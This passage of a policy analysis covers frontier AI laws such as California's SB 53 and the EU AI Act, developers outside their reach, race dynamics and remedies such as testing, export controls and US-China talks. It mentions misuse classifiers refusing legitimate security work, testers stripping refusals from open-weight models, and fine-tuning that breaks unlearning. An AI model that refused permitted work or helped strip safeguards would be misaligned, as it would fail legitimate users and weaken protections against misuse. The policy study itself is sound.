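Companies have little reason to escape a law that costs little to follow. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer, and AEI calls compliance estimates for AI rules "notoriously unreliable", but a rough comparison is still possible.

An Nvidia H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $1 to $2 an hour, the run costs $70 million to $140 million. This is the cheapest run that SB 53 covers, and the estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and data. If a developer hired 20 people at $500,000 a year each to write its framework, assess risks and file reports, it would spend $10 million a year, or 7% to 14% of the cost of that run. That is less than 2%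 of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which is more than $500 million.

The real added cost is probably lower. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, and that Anthropic endorsed the final version for roughly that reason. The law firm ZwillGen lists costlier provisions of SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, that SB 53 leaves out. They include annual third-party audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and fines set as a percentage of computing cost.

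Delays may matter more than staff costs. If a rule delays a release by two months and the best outside models are six months behind, the developer loses a third of its lead. SB 53 requires no approval before release, so it shouldn't cause such delays unless a developer writes them into its own framework. The EU's duties are heavier because providers must mitigate systemic risks. Newsom's proposals for independent testing and emergency shutdowns would also make California's law more expensive to comply with, and the Chinese carbon schemes suggest that companies may start to react before the law changes.

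### Moving, shrinking and splitting up

Moving a training run abroad would do very little to help a company avoid California's or the EU's frontier law, because neither depends on where the computers are. In practice, a company would have to give up its assets in California to escape the state's law, or its European customers to escape the EU's.

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has warned that some services could withdraw from states whose rules are too hard to meet (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was talking about state laws in general and mainly about smaller businesses, and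 his warning is conjecture so far.

The documented cases of regulation moving AI work across borders involve trade and investment rules, which cost companies far more than SB 53 does. Chinese developers got around American chip controls by renting the restricted chips in overseas data centres. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department did not issue a rule against this until 16 November 2026. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, reportedly because of American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. These cases show that AI companies can relocate quickly when a rule threatens their supply of chips or money, which a duty to publish a safety framework does not do.

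Staying just below a threshold is easier to imagine. Brookings mentions observers who worry that companies will stop short of 10^26 operations or structure themselves to keep revenue under $500 million, but it gives no example of either. It also wrongly says that no current model has passed 10^26 operations. OpenAI and xAI had both publicly done so by 2025. Leading developers want to use as much compute as they can, so they would fall behind if they stopped at the threshold. A developer that was going to end up near the threshold anyway has more reason to stay below it.

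Epoch AI's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute is 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is weak evidence that DeepSeek limited compute to stay under it. The estimate could easily be wrong by more than 3%, and a chip shortage would explain the figure just as well. A cluster of models just under the threshold, with very few just above it, would be stronger evidence. Staying under the threshold wouldn't guarantee an exemption from the rules that apply above it, because the Commission can also designate smaller models.

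SB 53's affiliate rule stops a parent company from using a small subsidiary to stay in the lower tier. A start-up in which a giant company holds a non-controlling minority stake could still stay in that tier, but avoiding the cost of a safety framework hardly seems worth reorganising a company for. The carbon studies have mixed findings on this kind of restructuring. Chen and colleagues report that some Chinese companies shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms, while companies under the schemes in Tokyo and Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well.

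### Products that Europeans get late or not at all

Companies sometimes delay or withhold products in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital markets. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next multimodal model, which could process images, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there.

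None of these delays was a response to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which didn't apply until August 2025. The delays show that big companies will hold products back from a market of 450 million people for a while when they think a rule is unclear or costly. It's less certain whether any developer has since kept a model out of Europe because of the frontier safety duties in particular.

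Meta went further with its licences. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gives people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, though Europeans may use products that other companies build with them. Llama 4's licence has the same exclusion. The Chinese company Tencent has released Hunyuan models under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

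Such a clause can take a developer outside the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company puts the model on that market anyway as part of its own system, the second company counts as the model's provider. But the clause doesn't stop a European criminal from downloading the weights, and someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. This seems the easiest form of arbitrage to carry out, and it removes the developer's duties while leaving the misuse risk almost unchanged.

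After refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, Meta still has to comply with the AI Act in some other way, although people often cite the refusal as a case of a company escaping regulation. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The refusal left the EU less sure what Meta would do, but it didn't move any AI work elsewhere.

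### Customers who switch to cheaper models

Many customers have moved to outside developers' models. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had grown from about 1% of its weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

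SB 53 can't have caused that growth, because it took effect in January 2026. The price gap is also far too large for compliance costs to explain. In UK AISI's hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If compliance cost Anthropic 2% of its revenue and it passed all of that on to customers, its prices would rise by about 2%. Customers already willing to pay 45 times DeepSeek's price would be unlikely to leave over a 2% increase.

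Refusals are a more plausible reason for users to leave. A security company whose legitimate work keeps setting off a misuse classifier may well turn to an open-weight model, and so may an attacker. SB 53 doesn't require classifiers, so this kind of leakage comes mostly from safeguards that developers adopted voluntarily. The law would cause it if California or the EU began to require specific safeguards.

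### China as an argument against state law

Outside developers have influenced regulation most clearly through lobbying by their American competitors. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that China was benefiting from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". It argued that state AI laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and could weaken American competitiveness and national security. It proposed exempting developers who joined a voluntary federal partnership from state rules on frontier model security. Google also asked for a federal policy to override what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, according to TechTarget.

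OpenAI uses the word "arbitrage" unusually, to mean that a law binds one competitor and not another, rather than that anyone is moving or restructuring to avoid it. The complaint is correct, since California would find it very hard to collect a fine from DeepSeek. The claim that this matters much to the competition is weaker. If SB 53 costs a large developer at most 2% of its revenue, it can't explain much of China's progress. The argument would be stronger against dozens of conflicting state laws, but New York and Illinois have largely followed California's approach, so a company can reuse most of its compliance work.

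There is also reason to doubt that DeepSeek inspired these requests. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* notes that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for "before anyone had heard of the Chinese open-source upstart".

The campaign to override state law has had mixed success. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives much of the chronology. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Donald Trump then turned to executive action, and ASIS International quotes him as writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

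*Executive Order 14365*, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, says that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", though it doesn't name China. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened states with "onerous" laws with the loss of some broadband funding. It also told federal agencies to look for ways to override state rules on disclosure and on altering a model's truthful outputs.

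Colorado has retreated the furthest. Its broad 2024 AI law was aimed mainly at discrimination, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Broadband Breakfast reports that the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with one based on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The suits probably added to the pressure to replace the law, though Colorado's own businesses and politicians had been fighting over it since it passed. The 2024 law wasn't a frontier safety law, and the campaign has so far left the frontier duties in SB 53 unchanged.

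Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version of what became the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year limit on preemption, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". Earlier in 2026, he withdrew his state bill, which had duties much like California's, but he plans to reintroduce it.

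Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues note that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to Lori Trahan's plan to let stronger state laws stand. The industry still has an economic argument. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

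### The opposite prediction

Strict rules in a large market sometimes spread beyond it, because global companies may find it easier to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change what they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law, and thought both were likely for parts of the Act.

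The de facto form depends on five conditions. The market has to be big enough that companies won't abandon it, the rules have to be stricter than elsewhere, and the regulator has to be competent. Customers have to be unlikely to switch when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality. Making separate versions also has to cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

Frontier AI meets the last condition only partly. If a developer removes dangerous biology from a model's training data to satisfy the EU, making a second model without that change would require another training run, so everyone gets the safer version. But misuse filters and account checks are software around the model, and a developer can set them differently for each country. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for safeguards built in during training than for those added at release.

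Open-weight models also weaken the condition about customers, because customers who dislike a compliant product have a cheap alternative. A company with no European sales has no reason to comply. Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast largely on multinational companies that already serve the EU, so it is weak evidence about a Chinese laboratory that only posts weights online.

Events since 2022 partly support the theory. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code of practice. Many are based outside Europe, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among them. A signature commits a company only in relation to the EU, so it doesn't prove that anything changed elsewhere. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is better evidence because the company uses it for both California and the EU, which suggests that it prefers to run one system rather than two.

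Governments have copied California's frontier AI law more visibly than the EU's. New York adopted California's two thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same 10^26 compute threshold, as do the safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Siegmann and Anderljung had anticipated a "California effect" on American federal law. Brookings also expects California's rules to shape what companies do in other states, even where the law doesn't require it, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to vary their safety practices by state.

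The Brussels effect and leakage can happen at the same time. Google and OpenAI have too much business in Europe and California to leave, so strict rules there probably raise their standards elsewhere. The same rules may also drive some of their most dangerous would-be users to developers without much business in either place.

### A race with one unregulated team

Leakage and arbitrage describe where activity goes. An outside developer could also put pressure on covered ones without taking any of their customers, by threatening to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race.

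In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

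A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower it. A large μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

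| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous here when teams know more about capabilities, because a leader that can see a close rival behind it takes more risks. The danger falls sharply when there is less enmity. When enmity is e = 0.5, two teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety.

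Armstrong and colleagues don't include a regulator, but one is easy to add to the version in which everyone knows every capability. Suppose e = 1 and a safety law covers companies A and B but not C. A is the most capable, B is 0.1 behind it, and C is 0.5 behind.

| Minimum safety level the law sets for A and B | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0.1 | 90% |
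| 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | C | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |

Without a law, A can't raise its safety level above 0.1 without being overtaken by B. A legal minimum of 0.5 stops A and B from undercutting each other, and C, which the law doesn't cover, still can't catch up. But a minimum of 0.8 slows A down so much that C can win with a safety level of almost 0.3. A disaster is therefore more likely under the stricter law than under the moderate one, though less likely than with no law.

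The result depends heavily on enmity. At e = 0.5, C would value its own risky win at 0.3 and A's careful win at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it wouldn't try to overtake. The minimum of 0.8 would then hold, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

This helps explain why covered developers seem to worry more about each other than about outside ones. The nearest competitor limits how careful the leader can be, and for OpenAI that is usually Anthropic or Google. A law that binds all three could relieve competitive pressure even though it leaves out DeepSeek, because it constrains the closest competitors. It stops helping when its requirements delay the leaders by more than their lead over the best outside developer, which most estimates put at three to eight months.

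The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes a single race with a single winner, but several AI companies have shared the market for years and keep releasing new models. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, though some, such as better security, may also protect its lead. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the model omits misuse of the losers' models, which is the main danger from open weights. Finally, it assumes that teams know how much risk they are taking. A real company in C's position might believe its safety level was 0.9 when it was 0.3, and then even low enmity wouldn't hold it back.

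## What could reduce the influence of developers outside the laws?

Legislators could extend SB 53 and the AI Act to more developers, and developers already covered could accept stricter conditions for citing a rival as a reason to weaken their safeguards. Governments could also try to slow developers outside the laws, help them protect their models, or agree on rules for all developers. Some of these measures could backfire.

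### Extending the laws

Lowering the compute thresholds would make the laws cover more developers, at least formally. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites DeepSeek, whose models fall outside SB 53 despite their weak safeguards.

A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which each took about 3 × 10^24 to train. It probably wouldn't change how their developers behave, because California would still struggle to enforce its rules against them. Small American developers, which the legislature wanted to spare, would have to comply.

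The threshold would also need frequent cuts. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, California would have to lower its threshold to an eighth of 10^26 within three years to keep covering the same capabilities. The state could recommend these cuts in its annual review of the definitions, which starts in 2027, but the legislature would have to act on each recommendation.

A capability threshold would instead cover any model that does well enough on, say, hacking tests, however little compute its developer used. The European Commission can already do something similar by designating a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an obvious candidate because it is only 3% below that threshold, but CAISI puts it eight months behind the frontier, so it might not count as matching the most advanced models.

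The main objection is timing, because a developer can calculate its training compute before training starts, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. If the Commission designates an open-weight model after its release, the developer has safety duties for a model it can no longer withdraw. Designation might be more useful as a warning about the developer's next model.

Tse and colleagues would set the threshold lower for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor users or close accounts. For example, a closed model might count as dangerous once it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and an open-weight one at 45%. They would also judge an open-weight model by what a well-equipped attacker could make it do after fine-tuning. But they recommend only light measures for open-weight models well below the closed frontier, which seems too lax for hacking risks. GLM-5.3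 was six to seven months behind and could still turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

Regulators could also put duties on the companies that distribute outside developers' models or run them for customers. Tse and colleagues consider these companies the main remaining place for identity checks and monitoring once a model's weights are public. Many of them have offices and customers in California or Europe, so they are easier to fine than a developer in Hangzhou.

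In the earlier example of 100 people trying to misuse a covered model with strict safeguards, 38 succeeded on the rival's model. If half of those 38 rented that model from hosting companies, and the companies started blocking 80% of those renters, about 23 people would still succeed. The covered developer's safeguards would also prevent more misuse, because the people it blocks would have fewer alternatives.

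California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made cloud computing companies check who their customers were. Singer and Phillips-Robins list this requirement among the provisions that drew criticism, and SB 53 left it out. Such checks are also easy to avoid, since anyone with enough hardware can run a downloaded model at home. If they were too strict, they could push attackers from hosts that watch for misuse to hosts that don't.

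### Conditions for citing a rival

Covered developers could fix many of the problems with competitor clauses themselves, or a legislature could make them do it.

The most useful condition would be a fixed floor, a level of protection that the developer names and keeps whatever its rivals do. This would stop the gradual decline that happens when companies underestimate each other's safeguards. Anthropic already has a floor for models that could help amateurs make known biological weapons. But a floor may force a developer to refuse requests that any downloaded model would fulfil, which is a good reason to set it lower for hacking than for biology, where amateurs are less able to switch to one.

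The developer should also have to get independent confirmation that the rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as the developer claims. This is realistic for open-weight models, since UK AISI published its hacking results for GLM-5.2 about a month after the model's release. For a closed model, the testers would need the rival's cooperation, and without it the developer should have to keep its safeguards.

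Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports could serve as a template. The reviewers assess whether a report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. But few organisations can do this work, and a developer that chooses its own reviewers may choose lenient ones.

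Public notice before a change would give critics time to find mistakes. Attackers might also learn from it which safeguard is about to weaken, so the notice should describe the size of the change and the reasons for it without explaining how the classifier works.

Finally, permission to relax a safeguard should expire. Otherwise a temporary weakness in a rival's model could permanently lower a developer's protection. Retesting to renew the permission costs money, but a developer that doesn't want to pay for it can go back to its old safeguards.

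These conditions would achieve little if a developer could avoid them by rewriting its framework, as Anthropic rewrote its own to drop its promise to pause. They would have to cover any reduction in safeguards that the developer justifies by pointing to a rival, including reductions made by changing the framework.

### A case from start to finish

Suppose a covered developer, A, has a model that blocks 95% of attempts to use it for hacking. On 1 March an outside developer, B, publishes the weights of a strong new model. A says its safeguards are now nearly pointless and asks to block only 60% of attempts.

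Independent testers remove the refusals from both models and run them on private hacking tasks. A's model solves 50 and B's solves 40, so the testers put the relative usefulness of B's model, q, at about 0.8. They also confirm that B's built-in refusals fail within an hour. So B's model is poorly protected, but it isn't quite as capable as A said.

The testers then estimate that 60% of the people A blocks could run B's model or rent access to it. That makes s × q equal to 0.48, rather than the 0.9 A had assumed. Blocking only 60% of attempts would add about 18 successful attacks per 100, compared with the 3 or 4 A expected.

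A's framework has a floor of 80% for hacking, so A can't go down to 60% anyway. It applies for 80%, which would add about 8 successes per 100 attempts. Its board accepts this because security staff would get many fewer refusals.

On 15 April, A publishes the testers' results and announces that the change will take effect on 15 May and expire on 15 November. Critics suggest relaxing the safeguards only for verified security staff. A replies that many security staff work for small firms whose identity it can't check, and goes ahead with the change.

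In July, A releases a stronger model that solves 80 of the same tasks. B's model is only about half as useful, so the permission doesn't apply to A's new model, which launches at 95%.

By November, software companies have fixed many of the flaws that B's model can find. The testers lower q for A's older model to 0.4, and s × q falls to 0.24. The relaxed safeguards now add about 11 successes per 100 attempts. A's board no longer thinks the benefit is worth the added risk, so the permission expires and A blocks 95% again.

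Under section 4.3 as OpenAI wrote it, A might have gone straight to 60% based on its own estimate of 3 or 4 extra successes, and nothing would have made it reconsider in November.

### Slowing the outside developers down

American export controls on chips are meant to widen the capability lag by limiting how much compute Chinese developers can get. The 16 November rule on chips rented abroad requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

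The controls probably slow Chinese developers, but they could also speed up China's chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thinks they are many years behind. If he is wrong, the US government will lose much of its influence over how quickly they progress.

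By limiting compute, chip controls also help keep Chinese models below the laws' compute thresholds, even if those models come close to the frontier by other means.

Defences against distillation target another source of the outside developers' progress. A covered developer can check who its customers are, look for coordinated accounts and hide its model's written reasoning. But stricter checks inconvenience honest customers, and hidden reasoning makes it harder for independent researchers to study a model. Blocking distillation might also leave an outside developer with a model that is less careful as well as weaker, because a model trained on Claude's answers may pick up some of Claude's refusals.

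Procurement bans stop government bodies from buying or using certain models. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems in early 2025. Such bans protect official data and deny the developer some income, but they hardly affect misuse, because criminals can still get the models elsewhere. They also don't seem to have hurt demand much, given how quickly Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's traffic grew that year. A broad ban could even backfire, because a company with no Western customers to lose has less reason to cooperate with regulators than DeepSeek had in Italy.

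### Helping them protect their models

Governments and covered developers could help outside developers improve their safeguards instead of slowing their progress. This would weaken the case for covered developers to relax their own safeguards, since competitor clauses depend on rivals having weak safeguards.

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, shows that at least one Chinese developer is interested in safeguards. According to the framework, Z.ai first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework recommends similarly staging or restricting the release of any model with moderate risks, and suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line.

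Help with filtering training data would probably be the most useful, since protections added later are easier to remove. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some methods meant to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge. Another idea is to confine a dangerous skill to one part of the model and leave that part out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

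Filtering also has limits, because a user can give the model the missing information through a web search or a document. Help with filtering could also backfire, since a weapons maker could use a detailed list of what to filter to learn what to look for. Tse and colleagues say that tests have made safeguards look more durable than they are, which may lead a developer to publish weights it would otherwise have kept back.

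### Talks between the United States and China

China's government can give DeepSeek and Z.ai orders that California can't enforce, so an agreement with China could directly reach the most important developers outside the laws. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held the first talks in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

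Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If Beijing required developers to pass common tests before publishing weights, the rule would affect outside models more than any law California could pass. Neither government has announced such a rule, and Beijing has a reason to avoid one because it promotes open-source AI to other countries.

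Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there doesn't seem to have been a separate formal session of the dialogue that month. According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement wouldn't change the safeguards on commercial models, and it is weak even as a military agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

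The talks may be useful even without binding rules. The former American officials in Chow's article argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's progress and the risks it faces. Better information would make it harder for covered developers to exaggerate what their Chinese rivals can do. But disputes over chips remain unresolved, and Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December.

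### Proposals from the leading companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) described its three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it.

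Embedded evaluators constrain only the companies that invite them in, which so far means covered developers. In Amodei's plan, Chinese developers matter mainly because they limit how far American ones can slow down. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei warns that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible.

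OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants to limit how much smarter than people AI systems can become, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, they would have to show they could reliably monitor what their models do. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November.

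OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives each one a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure its perplexity without the developer's help, so it is a convenient standard for checking developers outside the laws.

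How well a model predicts text is a poor measure of danger by itself. The result depends on the text and on how each model divides it into tokens, so everyone would need to use the same test and correct for differences in tokenization. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI accepts that developers would need other evaluations too.

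The larger problem is that nobody has to comply with OpenAI's proposal. It calls on "every frontier lab" to make the same basic commitment, but it gives no number for the first threshold and names nobody to enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. If only the current leaders signed up, an outside developer six months behind them could still reach the same threshold without having to show anything.

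An agreement among leading developers would still help, because covered developers are under more pressure from each other than from DeepSeek. OpenAI cites this pressure as a reason for common standards, since it paused work in September without knowing whether other companies were being as careful. Anthropic goes further in its policy, saying it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and for countries to harmonise their rules. That could bind outside developers too, but it would require new laws.

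### Is the lag already long enough?

Perhaps covered developers don't need any of these remedies, because outside developers are too far behind to stop them from being careful. Qian comes close to this view. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

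Qian also thinks that Americans overrate China's advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Epoch AI put the best open-weight models 8 points behind the frontier on its index in early 2026, and the frontier was rising by about 15 points a year. The table gives a rough estimate of how long that gap would last if all the leading developers slowed down together. The last column assumes that outside developers also slow down, to 12 points a year, because they have less to copy.

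| Leaders' pace | Gap closes if outside developers keep their pace | Gap closes if they slow to 12 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half the usual pace | 13 months | 21 months |
| Three-quarters of the usual pace | 26 months | More than 10 years |

So the leaders could slow down considerably for a year without losing their lead, if they slowed down together. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind other covered developers much sooner. The figures are also averages, and one unusually good open-weight release could close much of the gap at once.

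The lag is much less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack. If the lag doesn't change, every dangerous capability that appears at the frontier will be available to download about six months later, however careful the leading developers have been.

### Preparing for capabilities that anyone can download

This is the main argument for societal defences, which reduce the harm people can do with a model whoever made it. Tse and colleagues mention AI systems that detect cyberattacks, checks by DNA suppliers on customers' orders, and teaching people to recognise manipulation. They treat a society's resilience as part of the risk threshold, so whether an open-weight model is safe to release could change from year to year.

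Societal defences still work after someone has published a model's weights and removed its refusals. If a DNA supplier refuses to make a dangerous sequence, it doesn't matter whether the buyer got the design from Claude, GLM-5.3 or a textbook. Defenders can also run open-weight models on their own computers to look for security flaws.

The capability lag gives defenders some time to prepare. If the companies that maintain widely used software are among the selected users of a model like Mythos Preview, they can find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open-weight model. Six months is enough to fix a browser but may be far too short to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. Building laboratories that can detect a new disease early would probably take years.

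Covered developers can help by giving early warning of threats. Anthropic, for example, promises to identify the most worrying ways its models could help someone develop new biological weapons, and to recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them.

Defences work better against some threats than others. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly. Developers may also come to rely on these defences too much. A company could argue that its own biology safeguards matter less now that DNA suppliers check their orders. If the suppliers assumed that AI companies were blocking dangerous requests, both could weaken their checks at the same time.
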